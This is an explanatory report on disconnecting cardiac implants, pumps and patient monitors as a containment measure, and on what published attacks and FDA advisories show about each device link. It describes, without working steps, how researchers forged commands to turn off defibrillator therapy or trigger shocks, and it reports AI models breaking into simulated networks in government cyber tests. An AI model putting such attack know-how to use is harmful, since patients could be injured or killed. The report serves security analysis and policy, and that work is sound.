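# Reducing connectivity as a containment measure for AI in safety-critical devices

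## The devices, their links and the AI inside them

In July 2007, surgeons in Washington replaced the heart defibrillator of Dick Cheney, then vice president of the United States, because its battery had run down. Cheney's cardiologist, Jonathan Reiner, had told the manufacturer to disable the new unit's wireless function for fear that a terrorist could use it to stop Cheney's heart, according to CBS News' *Cheney's heart device altered to prevent assassination*. The public learned of this only in October 2013, when the two men talked about it on television.

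Reiner ordered a containment measure. Containment means limiting what can reach a system and what the system can reach, so that a fault or an attack stays small. Here it meant removing a link, which is any path by which data enters or leaves a device, such as radio, cable, a mobile network or a memory stick. Heart implants, hospital pumps, cars and factory controllers have such links, and a growing number of these machines also contain AI or take instructions from it. Cutting a link closes a way into the device but also ends any useful work the link was doing, so it can make the device safer or less safe, depending on the device, the link and the person relying on it.

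### What Cheney gave up

Advisory Board's *Dick Cheney opens up about his heart* (2013) names Medtronic as the manufacturer and loosely calls the missing feature "Wi-Fi". Medtronic's new wireless implants of those years used the Conexus system, which ran on a radio band for medical implants and had a design range of 6 to 16 feet, as BioWorld reported. None of the accounts names Cheney's model, so the best guide to what he lost is what Conexus offered other patients.

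Conexus mainly offered automatic reporting. The implant sent its data to a monitor in the patient's home, the monitor passed the data on, and the doctor received an alert if something had changed, according to BioWorld's report on the system's approval in May 2006. This worked even while the patient slept. European patients had the same implants before they had the wireless service, and until then they had to plug into a phone line to send any data, according to The Gray Sheet's *Medtronic is wireless in Europe*. Conexus also let doctors read the implant from across the room, and they did not have to bring equipment into the sterile area during surgery.

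Without the radio, Cheney's defibrillator could still sense a dangerous rhythm and deliver a shock. Presumably the doctors could still read and adjust it at close range, with a wand held over the chest, since that was the older method.

Four months after the operation, doctors examining Cheney for a lingering cough found atrial fibrillation, an abnormal rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, and corrected it the same day. The White House's *Statement on Vice President Cheney's Medical Procedure* (2007) calls the discovery incidental. A home monitor, which would have needed the missing radio, might or might not have caught the episode sooner, depending on how long it had lasted and which alerts the doctors had switched on.

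Reiner worried about an attack from "someone in the next hotel room, someone downstairs, someone on the rope line", and Cheney found the threat credible too. Adrian Culley, a security consultant who spoke to the BBC in 2013, agreed that an attack from close by was feasible but called the chance of success against Cheney "slim". A spokesman for the Institute of Risk Management thought a strong electromagnetic field was much more likely than a hacker to disrupt an implant. Reiner also acted before the first attack on a defibrillator was published in 2008, although Yoshi Kohno and colleagues had begun studying the security of these implants in 2006, as the University of Washington's *CNN* (2013) notes. Still, a vice president has enemies with money and patience, and has doctors close at hand. Both facts favoured cutting the connection, and neither is true of most people with a defibrillator.

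### What the implants do

A pacemaker keeps the heart from beating too slowly, and some patients would not live long without one. It senses the heartbeat through leads, which are thin insulated wires running into the heart, and supplies small electrical pulses when the heart's own rhythm falters.

An implantable defibrillator treats the opposite emergency, a rhythm so fast or disordered that the heart stops pumping properly. It may first try to break the rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing, and it gives a shock if that fails or doesn't suit the case. Many defibrillators can also work as pacemakers. In July 2007 Cheney described the new unit as a combination of the two and said the technology had "never gone off" in the six years since the first implant (The American Presidency Project's *Interview of the Vice President by Mark Knoller, CBS Radio* (2007)). A defibrillator can easily spend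 its whole working life monitoring the heart without giving a shock.

Both devices are sealed with the battery inside, so replacing the battery requires an operation. Lappegård and Moe (2021), in *Remote Monitoring of CIEDs*, estimate that surgeons implant between one and two million cardiac devices a year worldwide.

### The route the data takes

Inbound data on a link can change what the device does, while outbound data only reports on the device and the patient. Intercepting outbound data exposes private medical facts, but forging inbound data is more dangerous because it may let an attacker change or switch off a treatment.

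Most inbound data comes from the programmer, a clinic computer that reads an implant and changes its settings. At a check-up, a doctor or technician connects to the implant with a wand or by radio (the radio exchange is called telemetry). The outbound data are the stored heart recordings and the state of the battery and leads. The inbound data are settings for the lowest and highest pacing rates, the delays between pulses, and which treatments are switched on. The 2015 review *Security Challenges For Medical Devices* adds that the pacemaker may also need software updates. These are inbound too, and they change more than a setting does because they replace part of the firmware, the stored software that runs the device's basic functions.

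As late as 2019, reprogramming an implant required trained staff at the bedside, according to *Remote Control of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. Biotronik, a German manufacturer, now sells a programmer that a company specialist can operate over the internet while the patient sits next to it in a local clinic. Prasad, Tietz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, counted 38,943 such sessions in the United States between April 2022 and April 2025. In 93% of them, the remote specialist controlled the programmer rather than just viewing its screen. The clinician in the room has to start the session and can take back control. The team, which includes Biotronik staff, reports no adverse outcomes, though it did not track dropped connections.

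Programming a cardiac implant in a patient's home, with no programmer in the room, is still a goal. *Remote-control Interrogation, Testing, and Reprogramming of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Kloosterman, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest approach so far, in which a technician carried a programmer to each patient's house and a doctor operated it from elsewhere over a mobile connection. The link between the programmer and the implant is still short-range, but a command can now be sent from another city.

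The home monitor is a bedside unit or a phone app that collects the implant's data and relays it to the clinic. Nearly all the data it carries travels in that direction. *Long-Term Survival and Predictive Relevance of Nocturnal Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias* describes a Biotronik system whose daily report covers heart rate, how much the device has been pacing, any abnormal rhythms and any treatment given for them. Other manufacturers let the clinic choose how often the implant reports.

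*Security Challenges* described these home systems as read-only, meaning that they could collect data from an implant but not reprogram it. The software sets that limit. The radio itself works in both directions, because the monitor has to send the implant a request before the implant transmits any data. Conexus used one radio system for both the home monitor and the programmer, so switching that radio off to block forged commands would also stop the nightly reports, which is roughly the trade-off Cheney's doctors made.

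The home monitor sends the data to the manufacturer's servers. In Medtronic's CareLink network, the data travels by phone line or mobile connection over a private data network, and each monitor identifies itself with factory-installed credentials, according to *The MOnitoring Resynchronization dEvices and CARdiac patiEnts (MORE-CARE) Randomized Controlled Trial*. The monitor also receives a little data, since the clinic can set transmission dates through the network and the monitor may need software updates. None of this reaches the implant unless the monitor can pass it on.

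Clinic staff then read the data on a website. At this last link, data flows only outward from the implant, and a doctor who wants to change a setting has to go back to a programmer. Outbound data can still affect the implant indirectly, because doctors rely on it when they program the device. *Security Challenges* points out that if a faulty or compromised monitor uploads wrong values, the cardiologist may draw the wrong conclusion and choose settings that harm the patient.

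### Where the AI runs

Here, AI means a learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. An embedded AI system is a learned model that runs in or directly controls a physical device. Many automatic devices fall outside this definition. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, note that the automated insulin pumps then on the market did not use machine learning, although several ran sophisticated control algorithms and the team expected learned models to follow. By their count, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised more than 1,016 devices with machine learning by December 2024, about three-quarters of them for medical imaging.

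The model can run inside the device. Marsili and colleagues built a wearable heart monitor that detects atrial fibrillation on board, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Heart of Medicine* reports that it was 98% accurate and used less than 6 kilobytes of memory, about as much as two pages of plain text. This was a feasibility study, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many episodes the monitor missed or how many false alarms it raised. But the result does suggest that a useful model can be small enough for a device with very little memory or power to spare, such as an implant.

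The model can also run on a server. Medtronic's AccuRhythm does this, filtering false alarms out of the recordings that implanted heart monitors send (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*).

The work can also be split between the device and the cloud. Mitra and colleagues describe d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. Part of it runs on the patient's phone, and other parts may run in the cloud. Glucose readings are either entered by hand or sent through the cloud from a linked meter.

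Where the model runs affects which way the important data flows. A server that sorts recordings for a doctor needs only outbound data from the implant. A server that calculates a dose sends data back to change the treatment, and if a pump acts on that data without a person checking it, the inbound data directly controls the treatment. Heart implants could move in this direction. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, researchers are exploring the use of reinforcement learning, a method in which a model improves through feedback on its own actions, to adapt an implant's settings continuously.

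### What containment is for

Containing a device can have either of two goals, and cutting its link helps much more with one than with the other.

The first aim is to keep outsiders from reaching the device. This was Reiner's aim, and disabling a radio serves it directly, at least against anyone who would have connected by radio. The second is to limit what the device's own software can affect, in case that software is wrong. *Security Challenges* makes nearly the same distinction between security, which protects the device from its surroundings, and safety, which protects the surroundings, above all the patient, from the device.

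If a defibrillator's software, learned or not, mistakes a harmless rhythm for a deadly one, it will shock the patient whether or not the device has a radio, because the shock travels down the lead. A limit on the software itself would help, such as a maximum pacing rate it cannot exceed. Cutting a link reduces harm from the software's own behavior only where that harm passes through the link, for instance when the software sends bad data to a clinic or bad commands to another machine. If an outsider takes control of the software, a limit that holds against its mistakes may also hold against the intruder's commands.

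Either benefit comes with three drawbacks. The first is losing whatever the device or its AI can do only while connected. The second is that a device nobody can reach remotely is hard to update, so a flaw in its firmware or its model may stay there until someone brings the patient in or replaces the unit. The third is losing remote monitoring, which lets a clinic check on the patient and the device between visits. *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement* (Varma, 2023) describes remote monitoring as a standard of care for heart implants, strongly recommended since 2015. The wireless version had been on the American market for about a year in 2007, when Cheney's doctors did without it.

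## What published attacks on cardiac devices showed about each link

The first published attack on a defibrillator came in March 2008, eight months after Cheney's operation. Dan Halperin, Yoshi Kohno and colleagues showed that they could read and reprogram a Medtronic implant by radio without authorisation. Over the next decade, other researchers found weaknesses in longer-range radios, clinic programmers, home monitors and the connections to manufacturers' servers. The attacks differ a good deal in how close the attacker must be and how many patients one attack could reach, and these differences largely determine how much safety a patient gains from cutting a particular link.

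### Short-range telemetry

Halperin's team tested a Maximo DR, a defibrillator that Medtronic had sold since 2003. According to Scientific American, they chose it because it was typical, with both pacing and shock functions. They worked on a laboratory bench, with no patient involved and their equipment within a few centimetres of the implant. To prepare, they needed a clinic programmer to study, laboratory radio equipment, and the expertise to work out an unpublished protocol (the rules by which two devices exchange data).

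The news release *Researchers Hack Defibrillators* (2008) describes how researchers extracted private medical information from an implanted defibrillator and changed its settings. They could also switch off its treatments or make it deliver a shock. The implant had no way to check who was sending a command, so the short range of its telemetry was the patient's main protection.

The short range protects patients because an attacker who has to hold equipment almost against someone's chest can attack only one person at a time and runs a high risk of being noticed. Medtronic (2013) rated the security risk for heart implants in general as low because an attacker would have to be close to the patient. That argument is reasonable for the Maximo, but by 2013 Medtronic had been selling implants for seven years with the Conexus radio, which could communicate across a room.

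Short-range telemetry is also the hardest link to give up, because doctors need some way to program an implant after surgery.

### Longer-range telemetry

In 2016, Eduard Marin and five colleagues in Belgium and Britain published an attack on a newer defibrillator. They did not name the model, but said it was widely used, belonged to the latest generation and had a radio that worked at two to five metres. They had no inside knowledge of the protocol and worked it out with inexpensive equipment that anyone could buy. In laboratory tests they obtained private data and interfered with the implant's availability, and gave evidence that other attacks could endanger a patient.

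The longer range is the obvious change from 2008. The low cost also matters, because manufacturers had relied partly on the obscurity of their protocols, and a small university team had overcome that obscurity with ordinary equipment.

All six researchers were later among those credited with reporting the weaknesses in Conexus that the US government made public in March 2019. According to *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the system did not encrypt data or check who was sending a command and whether they had permission to give it. Someone within range while the radio was on could therefore read or change the implant's memory, and so change how the device worked. Mulero (2019), in *FDA, DHS Alert to Cybersecurity Flaws Affecting Medtronic Cardiac Devices, Programmers, Monitors*,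 reported that hundreds of thousands of Medtronic implants, monitors and programmers had the problem.

CISA scored the missing checks 9.3 on a standard ten-point scale, which measures the technical severity of a weakness but not how likely anyone is to exploit it. CISA also said that an attacker must have equipment that can communicate over Conexus, be within short range, and reach the implant while its radio is active.

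The last condition is restrictive because a Conexus session in the clinic has to begin with a short-range exchange, and elsewhere the radio comes on only briefly, to send scheduled reports and certain safety notices. Remote monitoring itself therefore creates most of the opportunity for an attack outside the clinic. Scheduling fewer reports would shorten the exposure, but the doctor would also receive data from the device less often.

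The findings partly support Reiner's concern. The affected models include the Concerto and the Virtuoso, which Medtronic was selling when Cheney had his operation. If Cheney had one of these, its radio would have accepted commands from a stranger. But "someone in the next hotel room" would have needed the right equipment, good timing, and a signal that got through the wall, and someone "downstairs" would probably have been out of range.

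Medtronic responded by adding controls that detect improper use of the radio and react to it. For some models, it also developed software patches that clinics install during office visits. According to Mulero, Medtronic and the FDA both held that the devices' benefits still outweighed the risks.

### Programmers

A device programmer can send an implant every command a doctor might need, so an attacker who controls the programmer does not need to work out the radio protocol.

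Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, of the security firm Whitescope, studied Medtronic's CareLink 2090 programmer and the network that supplied its software. ICS-CERT, the US government team that then issued such advisories, published their findings in February 2018 in *Medtronic 2090 Carelink Programmer Vulnerabilities*. The danger appeared small at the time because an attacker needed physical access to a programmer and would gain only a login that could read files on the software network, not change them. ICS-CERT concluded that nobody could exploit the two weaknesses remotely and scored both below 5 out of 10 for severity. Medtronic judged its existing controls sufficient and planned no update.

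Eight months later, after a further review with the FDA and the two researchers, Medtronic changed its assessment and acknowledged that an attacker might be able to exploit some of the weaknesses remotely. According to Medtronic's *CareLink™ 2090 and CareLink Encore™ 29901 programmers* (2018), the attacker could potentially load non-Medtronic software onto a programmer, which could harm a patient. The notices describe what the weaknesses would allow but report no test on an implant. They also give no attack distance, though the attacker's distance from the patient would hardly matter in a network attack because the programmer is already in the room with the patient.

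Medtronic then closed the software network to outside access and sent representatives to clinics to install each update on the programmers by hand. It had reopened the network by January 2020, after fixing the weaknesses. Doctors could keep treating patients in the meantime because these programmers don't need a network connection to program an implant. Disconnecting therefore caused fairly little disruption. A clinic that relies on a distant specialist to operate its programmer, as Biotronik's customers do, would lose much more by disconnecting.

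Rios and Butts also reported that Medtronic's programmers stored patients' medical and personal data, which anyone with physical access to the machine might obtain. CISA's *Medtronic 9790, 2090 CareLink, and 29901 Encore Programmers* includes Medtronic's advice to stop using the oldest of the three models. Disconnecting a programmer from the network doesn't protect the data from someone with physical access, because it is already stored on the machine.

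### Home monitors

In the best-known dispute over these devices, the investment firm Muddy Waters announced on 25 August 2016 that it had bet against the shares of St. Jude Medical, an American manufacturer of heart implants. It based the bet on research by a security company, MedSec, which had concluded that St. Jude's devices were vulnerable to attack. MedSec had a financial arrangement with Muddy Waters and would also profit if the shares fell. St. Jude had no warning of the findings, according to MD+DI's *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back*. Its shares fell by as much as 10% that day.

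St. Jude, which had agreed to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion, rejected the claims, saying that MedSec had analysed outdated software and didn't understand medical devices. Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016) reported that the company sued MedSec and Muddy Waters on 7 September, accusing them of spreading false information for profit.

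Like St. Jude, researchers at the University of Michigan doubted MedSec's report. They reproduced the error messages that MedSec had offered as evidence, without any security flaw being involved. *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016) quotes Kevin Fu, who led the university's medical device security centre, as saying, "We're not saying the report is false." Fu called it inconclusive. His criticism of this first report was fair, because readers had to take a good deal on trust from people with money at stake.

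Better evidence came in October, when Muddy Waters filed a report by the security firm Bishop Fox as part of its legal defence. The firm used a modified Merlin@home, St. Jude's bedside monitor, to send commands to implants. It succeeded from 10 feet away and estimated that extra equipment might extend the range to 100 feet, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News. It found that an attacker could turn off a defibrillator's treatment and then trigger a shock that causes a deadly heart rhythm. Doctors use the same shock function to test new implants.

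Matthew Green, a cryptographer who took part, describes the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. The team watched MedSec carry out the attack, then repeated it with a second monitor in less than three hours. They tested the implant on a bench, not in a patient, and confirmed the shocks by measuring its electrical output. They needed physical access to a monitor and used software that MedSec had already written, so their time is a poor guide to how long it would take to develop the attack from scratch. Green discloses that he was paid by Bishop Fox, which was working for Muddy Waters' lawyers.

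The attack worked because only the monitor's software limited it to reading data from the implant. The implant would accept a treatment command from a monitor whose software someone had changed. Green's main criticism was that St. Jude's implants didn't require close physical contact before carrying out such a command. With that requirement, a patient could have kept the nightly reports without this particular danger.

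Monitors are also much harder to keep track of than programmers, which mostly stay in clinics. Monitors sit in patients' bedrooms, and people sell used ones online.

The team did not show that an attacker could take over monitors through the internet or St. Jude's servers. Such an attack might put many patients at risk at once, but Green called it "strictly hypothetical" because MedSec had not identified a way to do it.

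Part of that gap closed in January 2017. According to CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), MedSec had found that the monitor and St. Jude's servers did not verify each other's identity, so a highly skilled remote attacker might intercept or influence the data passing between them. St. Jude confirmed the weakness and released new monitor software, which the monitors would download automatically over several months. According to the American Hospital Association (2017), the FDA went further in its own notice, warning that someone could use the weaknesses to alter an implant's programming, run down its battery or cause inappropriate pacing or shocks.

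MedSec was right that the system had serious weaknesses, although its first report did not prove it and its business arrangement gave everyone a reason to be suspicious. St. Jude denied all the claims but confirmed a flaw five months later. Abbott, which had bought St. Jude by then, eventually settled with Muddy Waters and issued a firmware update for the implants (Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017)). Still, neither Green's account nor the government advisory describes a test of the entire route from the internet through the monitor to an implant.

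Medtronic had a problem similar to St. Jude's. Peter Morgan, who also helped report the Conexus weaknesses, found that someone could use the company's MyCareLink monitor to change an implant's memory. The attacker would need physical access to the monitor, a high level of skill, and an implant close by, according to CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor*. Medtronic promised a series of automatic updates over the monitor's own connection. Like St. Jude's fix, these could reach only monitors that were plugged in and online, so a patient who unplugged the monitor out of fear would have missed the repair.

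### What the absence of reported harm is worth

Nobody has publicly reported an attack on a patient through any of these weaknesses. According to the 2008 news release, there had never been a known case. The FDA had no reports of harm when it issued its Merlin@home notice in 2017, and Medtronic had none connected with its programmers when it last updated its bulletin in 2020.

This record is good evidence that some kinds of attack have not happened. A criminal who threatened thousands of patients for ransom would have to make the threat known, and an attack that set off shocks in many people on the same day would be hard to miss, so we would almost certainly have heard of either.

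It is much weaker evidence against a quiet attack on one person. Implants keep detailed records of the heart but record little about who has been communicating with them. A Conexus implant could not verify who sent a command, so even with a perfect log, investigators might not have been able to tell a forged command from a doctor's. A death caused by an attack could also look natural, because people who receive defibrillators are already at risk of sudden death, and a battery drained early could easily pass for a manufacturing fault. Investigators would look for an attack only if they had a reason to suspect one, and even then they might find nothing.

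A rough calculation shows how much estimates of the attack rate depend on detection. Suppose half a million people carry a vulnerable implant for ten years, a total of five million patient-years, and nobody reports an attack. Under the usual statistical rule, when the count is zero, the expected number could still plausibly be as high as three. If every attack came to light, the true rate would probably be below one per 1.7 million patient-years. If only one attack in a hundred came to light, that limit would rise to about one per 17,000. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real detection rate. Both figures are upper limits, and the true number of attacks may well be zero.

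Attackers' likely motives are a better reason than the absence of reported attacks to think that the risk to most patients has been low. Someone who wants to kill a particular person usually has easier methods, and Green thought that few people would ever face such a sophisticated assassin. Green worried more about a single attacker reaching thousands of patients through a manufacturer's servers. If Green is right, the internet connection is a greater concern than the radio for ordinary patients, though not for someone like Cheney.

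Manufacturers and their critics have both overstated what the record shows. The National Press Foundation, an American organisation that trains journalists, wrote in *Protecting Medical Devices That Transmit Patient Data from Hacking, Ransomware* (2022) that an internet-connected pacemaker "can't be hacked to kill you". The article summarised a session part-sponsored by Medtronic. No one has publicly demonstrated such an attack over the internet from start to finish. But Bishop Fox's team had made a defibrillator deliver a potentially fatal shock from several feet away, so "can't" is too strong for heart implants in general. Muddy Waters, one of the critics, had a strong incentive to make a bench test sound like an imminent danger.

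### Whether older threat estimates still hold

Most of these risk estimates were made between 2008 and 2020 and assumed a human attacker. CISA's phrase "high skill" meant that few people could carry out the attack. That assumption is less reliable now that AI can supply much of the skill.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the institute had not planted any flaw for them to find. The institute's report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, names the models, both from OpenAI, and puts the median cost for the newer one at $168. The report adds that the models ran with their safeguards off, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave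 them more initial access than the institute had intended.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulated network, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). This is a good reason to distrust a skill estimate from 2017, though it would be unwise to extend the trend across the ten-year life of an implant.

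Real attackers are also using AI. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were working faster, at larger scale and at lower cost, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Earlier that month the centre's head, Richard Horne, had warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable" (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Medical devices contain many such weaknesses. Conexus, for example, had been on the market for almost 13 years before the public learned that it lacked basic checks.

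Neither British finding transfers directly to an implant's radio, however. The AISI test used a company network, where a program can move between computers remotely. To reach an implant by radio, someone still has to bring equipment within a few metres of the patient while the radio is on. AI doesn't remove either condition, so it can't repeat the attack on a thousand patients in different houses. The NCSC was describing attacks on organisations, where criminals can profit by attacking many targets. That is hard to do when each attack requires someone to be near the victim.

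AI could still make the preparation easier. Marin's team had to work out an unpublished protocol, and a capable model might save an attacker the most time on that kind of analysis. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, which is closer to this problem than a simulated office network. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for an earlier model, but none in the most difficult category (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). These results suggest that designers should no longer count on an obscure protocol to keep people out, though they don't show that the model could attack a heart implant.

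The British results apply much more directly to the other end of the chain: the manufacturer's servers, the network that updates programmers, and the hospital's own systems. An attacker can reach these computers from anywhere, and one successful attack there could affect the most patients. The older estimates therefore need more revision for some links than for others. The need to be near the patient still protects against most radio attacks, but a "high skill" requirement is no longer very reassuring when the weakness is on the internet side.

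Kyle Erickson, a product security director at Medtronic, said at the 2022 press session that an implant might stay in a patient for 10 to 12 years and that designing for future threats over that time was "very difficult". A defibrillator implanted in December 2026 may still be in use in 2038, and its designers had to choose its radio hardware before they knew what attackers would be able to do even in 2026.

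## How regulators chose between patching, limiting and disconnecting

When someone finds a weakness in a device patients already depend on, the manufacturer can repair the software, limit the connection that exposes the weakness, or disconnect the device. The regulator can also tell people to stop using the device. The FDA faced this choice in four cases between 2015 and 2025, and its advice ranged from unplugging a device to keeping one plugged in.

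In *Cybersecurity*, a web page that lists its alerts since 2013, the FDA writes that it knows of no injury, death or targeted attack in any of these cases. It was therefore acting each time on what an attacker might do, so reported harm doesn't explain why its responses ranged from patching to disconnecting.

### Hospira's Symbiq pumps, 2015

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. Hospira's Symbiq pump could connect to a hospital's information system by cable or wirelessly. Hospitals used that connection to update its drug library, a stored list of drugs and dose limits that helps the pump detect a wrong dose.

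Billy Rios found serious flaws in several Hospira drug pumps in 2014, according to SecurityWeek's *FDA Issues Alert Over Vulnerable Hospira Drug Pumps*. Hospira confirmed that someone could take control of a Symbiq pump through the hospital's network and change the dose it delivered.

On 31 July 2015 the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps. Finkle (2015), in *FDA warns of security flaw in Hospira infusion pumps*, reported that this was the first time the agency had advised hospitals to stop using a device because of a cybersecurity weakness. Hospitals couldn't replace all their pumps immediately, so the FDA suggested disconnecting them from the network in the meantime. It warned that staff would then have to update each pump's drug library by hand, which takes a lot of work and can introduce mistakes (reprinted in Payne, 2015, *Class 1 Recall*).

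Suppose a hospital had 300 pumps and four library updates a year. Staff would have to do 1,200 updates by hand each year, and a mistake in any of them could leave a pump with the wrong dose limit until somebody noticed. The FDA was asking hospitals to accept more of these ordinary errors in return for protection from an attack that nobody had yet seen, and it did not estimate either risk in its notice.

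The FDA probably found it easier to advise hospitals to stop using the Symbiq pump because Hospira was already retiring it. The company had stopped making the pump for unrelated reasons and expected to have it off the market by the end of the year. In the meantime, it offered a software update that closed some of the ways into the pump. Rios had also found flaws in Hospira pumps that were staying on the market, and the FDA had issued a warning about two other models in May, but it did not tell hospitals to stop using those.

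Hospira had argued that an attacker would first need to get through several layers of hospital security, including firewalls. John Halamka, the chief information officer of a Boston hospital, also wanted medical devices behind firewalls on private networks, but told Reuters that the manufacturers were ultimately responsible for securing them. Halamka had the better argument, because pumps that rely on a hospital's firewall are vulnerable wherever a hospital secures its network poorly.

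### Medtronic's programmers, 2018

Medtronic's programming devices in clinics could receive new software over the internet or from a USB stick. DAIC's *FDA Says Medtronic is Updating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of its Implantable Cardiac Device* (2018) explains that the updates included firmware for implants as well as software for the programmers. The internet route was vulnerable because a programmer didn't check that it was still on a private connection before downloading.

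Rios and Jonathan Butts told Medtronic about the weaknesses in January 2017, according to CyberScoop's *FDA warns users of cyber vulnerability in pacemaker programmers*. Medtronic published bulletins in February and June 2018 but left the route open, though ICS-CERT noted that it added regular checks on the files in its software network. In August the two researchers showed at the Black Hat security conference how a hacker could run malicious firmware on a programmer and make life-threatening changes to a patient's care. Suzanne Schwartz, a senior cybersecurity official at the FDA, attended.

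The FDA approved blocking the internet route on 5 October, and Medtronic announced the closure on 11 October, 21 months after the researchers' first report. Schwartz said the risk of leaving the weakness alone was "too great". The public demonstration may well have helped change the company's position, though Medtronic attributed the change in its notices to a further review with the FDA and the researchers.

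Medtronic closed one of the programmer's connections and left the others in place. The company told clinics in its *Urgent Field Safety Notice Software Distribution Network & Associated Programmers* (2018) that they could keep using other network features. Clinics that already used USB did not have to change anything, but the others now depended on visits from Medtronic's representatives.

Davis reported in *Medical device vendor disables internet updates over hacking risk, FDA alerts* that about 34,000 units were affected. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic CareLink Encore 29901 Programmer* (2018) lists 4,072 units of the Encore, one of the two models. Class 2 is the middle of the FDA's three levels of seriousness. The word "recall" is slightly misleading, since the programmers stayed in the clinics and doctors kept using them.

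A USB stick can also carry malicious software. But an attacker would have to get an infected stick into each clinic, whereas one who compromised an update network might reach many clinics from one place. The network closure lasted nearly 16 months, until 30 January 2020, according to Medtronic's *Security bulletins* (2018).

### Medtronic's Conexus radio, 2019

The FDA gave almost the opposite advice about Conexus, the radio system that accepted commands without checking who had sent them. In *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices, Programmers, and Home Monitors* (2019), it told doctors to remind patients to keep their home monitors plugged in. The FDA and Medtronic both judged that the benefits of monitoring outweighed the risk, and Medtronic cited earlier detection of abnormal rhythms, fewer hospital visits and better survival.

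According to the notice, doctors also had no setting to turn the radio off. Dick Cheney's cardiologist had gone to the manufacturer to have the radio in Cheney's implant disabled, but an ordinary patient's doctor could hardly expect to do the same. Otherwise, the only way to get rid of the radio was to remove the implant, and the FDA advised against replacing an implant solely because of this weakness.

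Patients could still unplug the monitor, but that would have stopped the reports and alerts, which were the main benefit of the link, and left the vulnerable radio in the patient's chest.

Medtronic therefore patched the implants, which took a long time. It released the first patches in January 2020, ten months after the public warning, and more until June 2021, according to a bulletin that it kept updating (Medtronic, 2019). The company told HIPAA Journal that it had to develop and validate each update and then put it through regulatory review. Clinics also had to update their programmers before using them to patch implants. Medtronic (2021) told doctors that patients could wait for their next scheduled visit, and warned that pandemic restrictions might delay the programmer updates.

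The patch itself partly limited the device's radio link. Medtronic said it reduced the time the radio is active and the number of ways to attack the device. CISA passed on advice to use home monitors only in private places and programmers only in controlled clinical settings.

Some implants apparently never got a patch. Eight of the model lines that CISA listed as affected, including the Concerto and the Virtuoso, do not appear on its list of patched devices, although Medtronic called its 2021 release the final phase. These were mostly older models, and patients who had them kept the benefits of the radio but remained exposed to its original vulnerability.

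Biotronik, a competitor, said its home monitoring system cannot send treatment commands to an implant. The company was describing its own product, but if the claim is right, a patient could have home monitoring without exposing the treatment settings to the same link.

### Contec's patient monitors, 2025

A patient monitor displays vital signs such as heartbeat, temperature and blood pressure. The Contec CMS8000, made in China and also sold under other names, can send these readings over a network so that staff can check them from another room.

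On 30 January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned that an unauthorised person might take control of the Contec CMS8000 patient monitor remotely. The monitor also sent patient data to an outside internet address, and its software contained what both agencies called a backdoor, a hidden way past the normal security controls. An attacker might be able to exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* explains that if a monitor malfunctions, staff may respond wrongly to the vital signs it displays.

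The FDA's advice in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) depended on how people used the monitor. If someone was always there to look at the screen, the monitor could stay in use with its network cable unplugged and any wireless connection turned off. Anyone who relied on viewing the readings remotely should stop using the monitor and find another. Patients who couldn't turn off their monitor's wireless connection should also stop using it. The FDA had authorised only the wired version but knew that wireless ones were on sale.

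CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)* recommends that hospitals take the monitors off the network or, if they cannot, block the outside addresses that the monitors try to contact.

Contec's patch arrived in July, five months after the warning, and removed the monitor's networking altogether. Hospitals that had relied on viewing patients remotely therefore did not regain that ability. For everyone else, the patch had the same effect as unplugging the network cable, but permanently. Installing it required specialist skill, so the FDA told patients and clinicians not to attempt it and directed hospital technical staff to Contec.

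### The argument over the backdoor

The security company Claroty bought a CMS8000, examined its firmware and disagreed with the government. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* concluded that the monitor probably had a badly insecure design rather than a hidden backdoor. Contec had printed the suspicious address in its manual and told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer, which a manufacturer hiding a backdoor would be unlikely to do. The researchers could also start the update process only by pressing a button on the monitor, and they found no server offering updates at that address on the internet.

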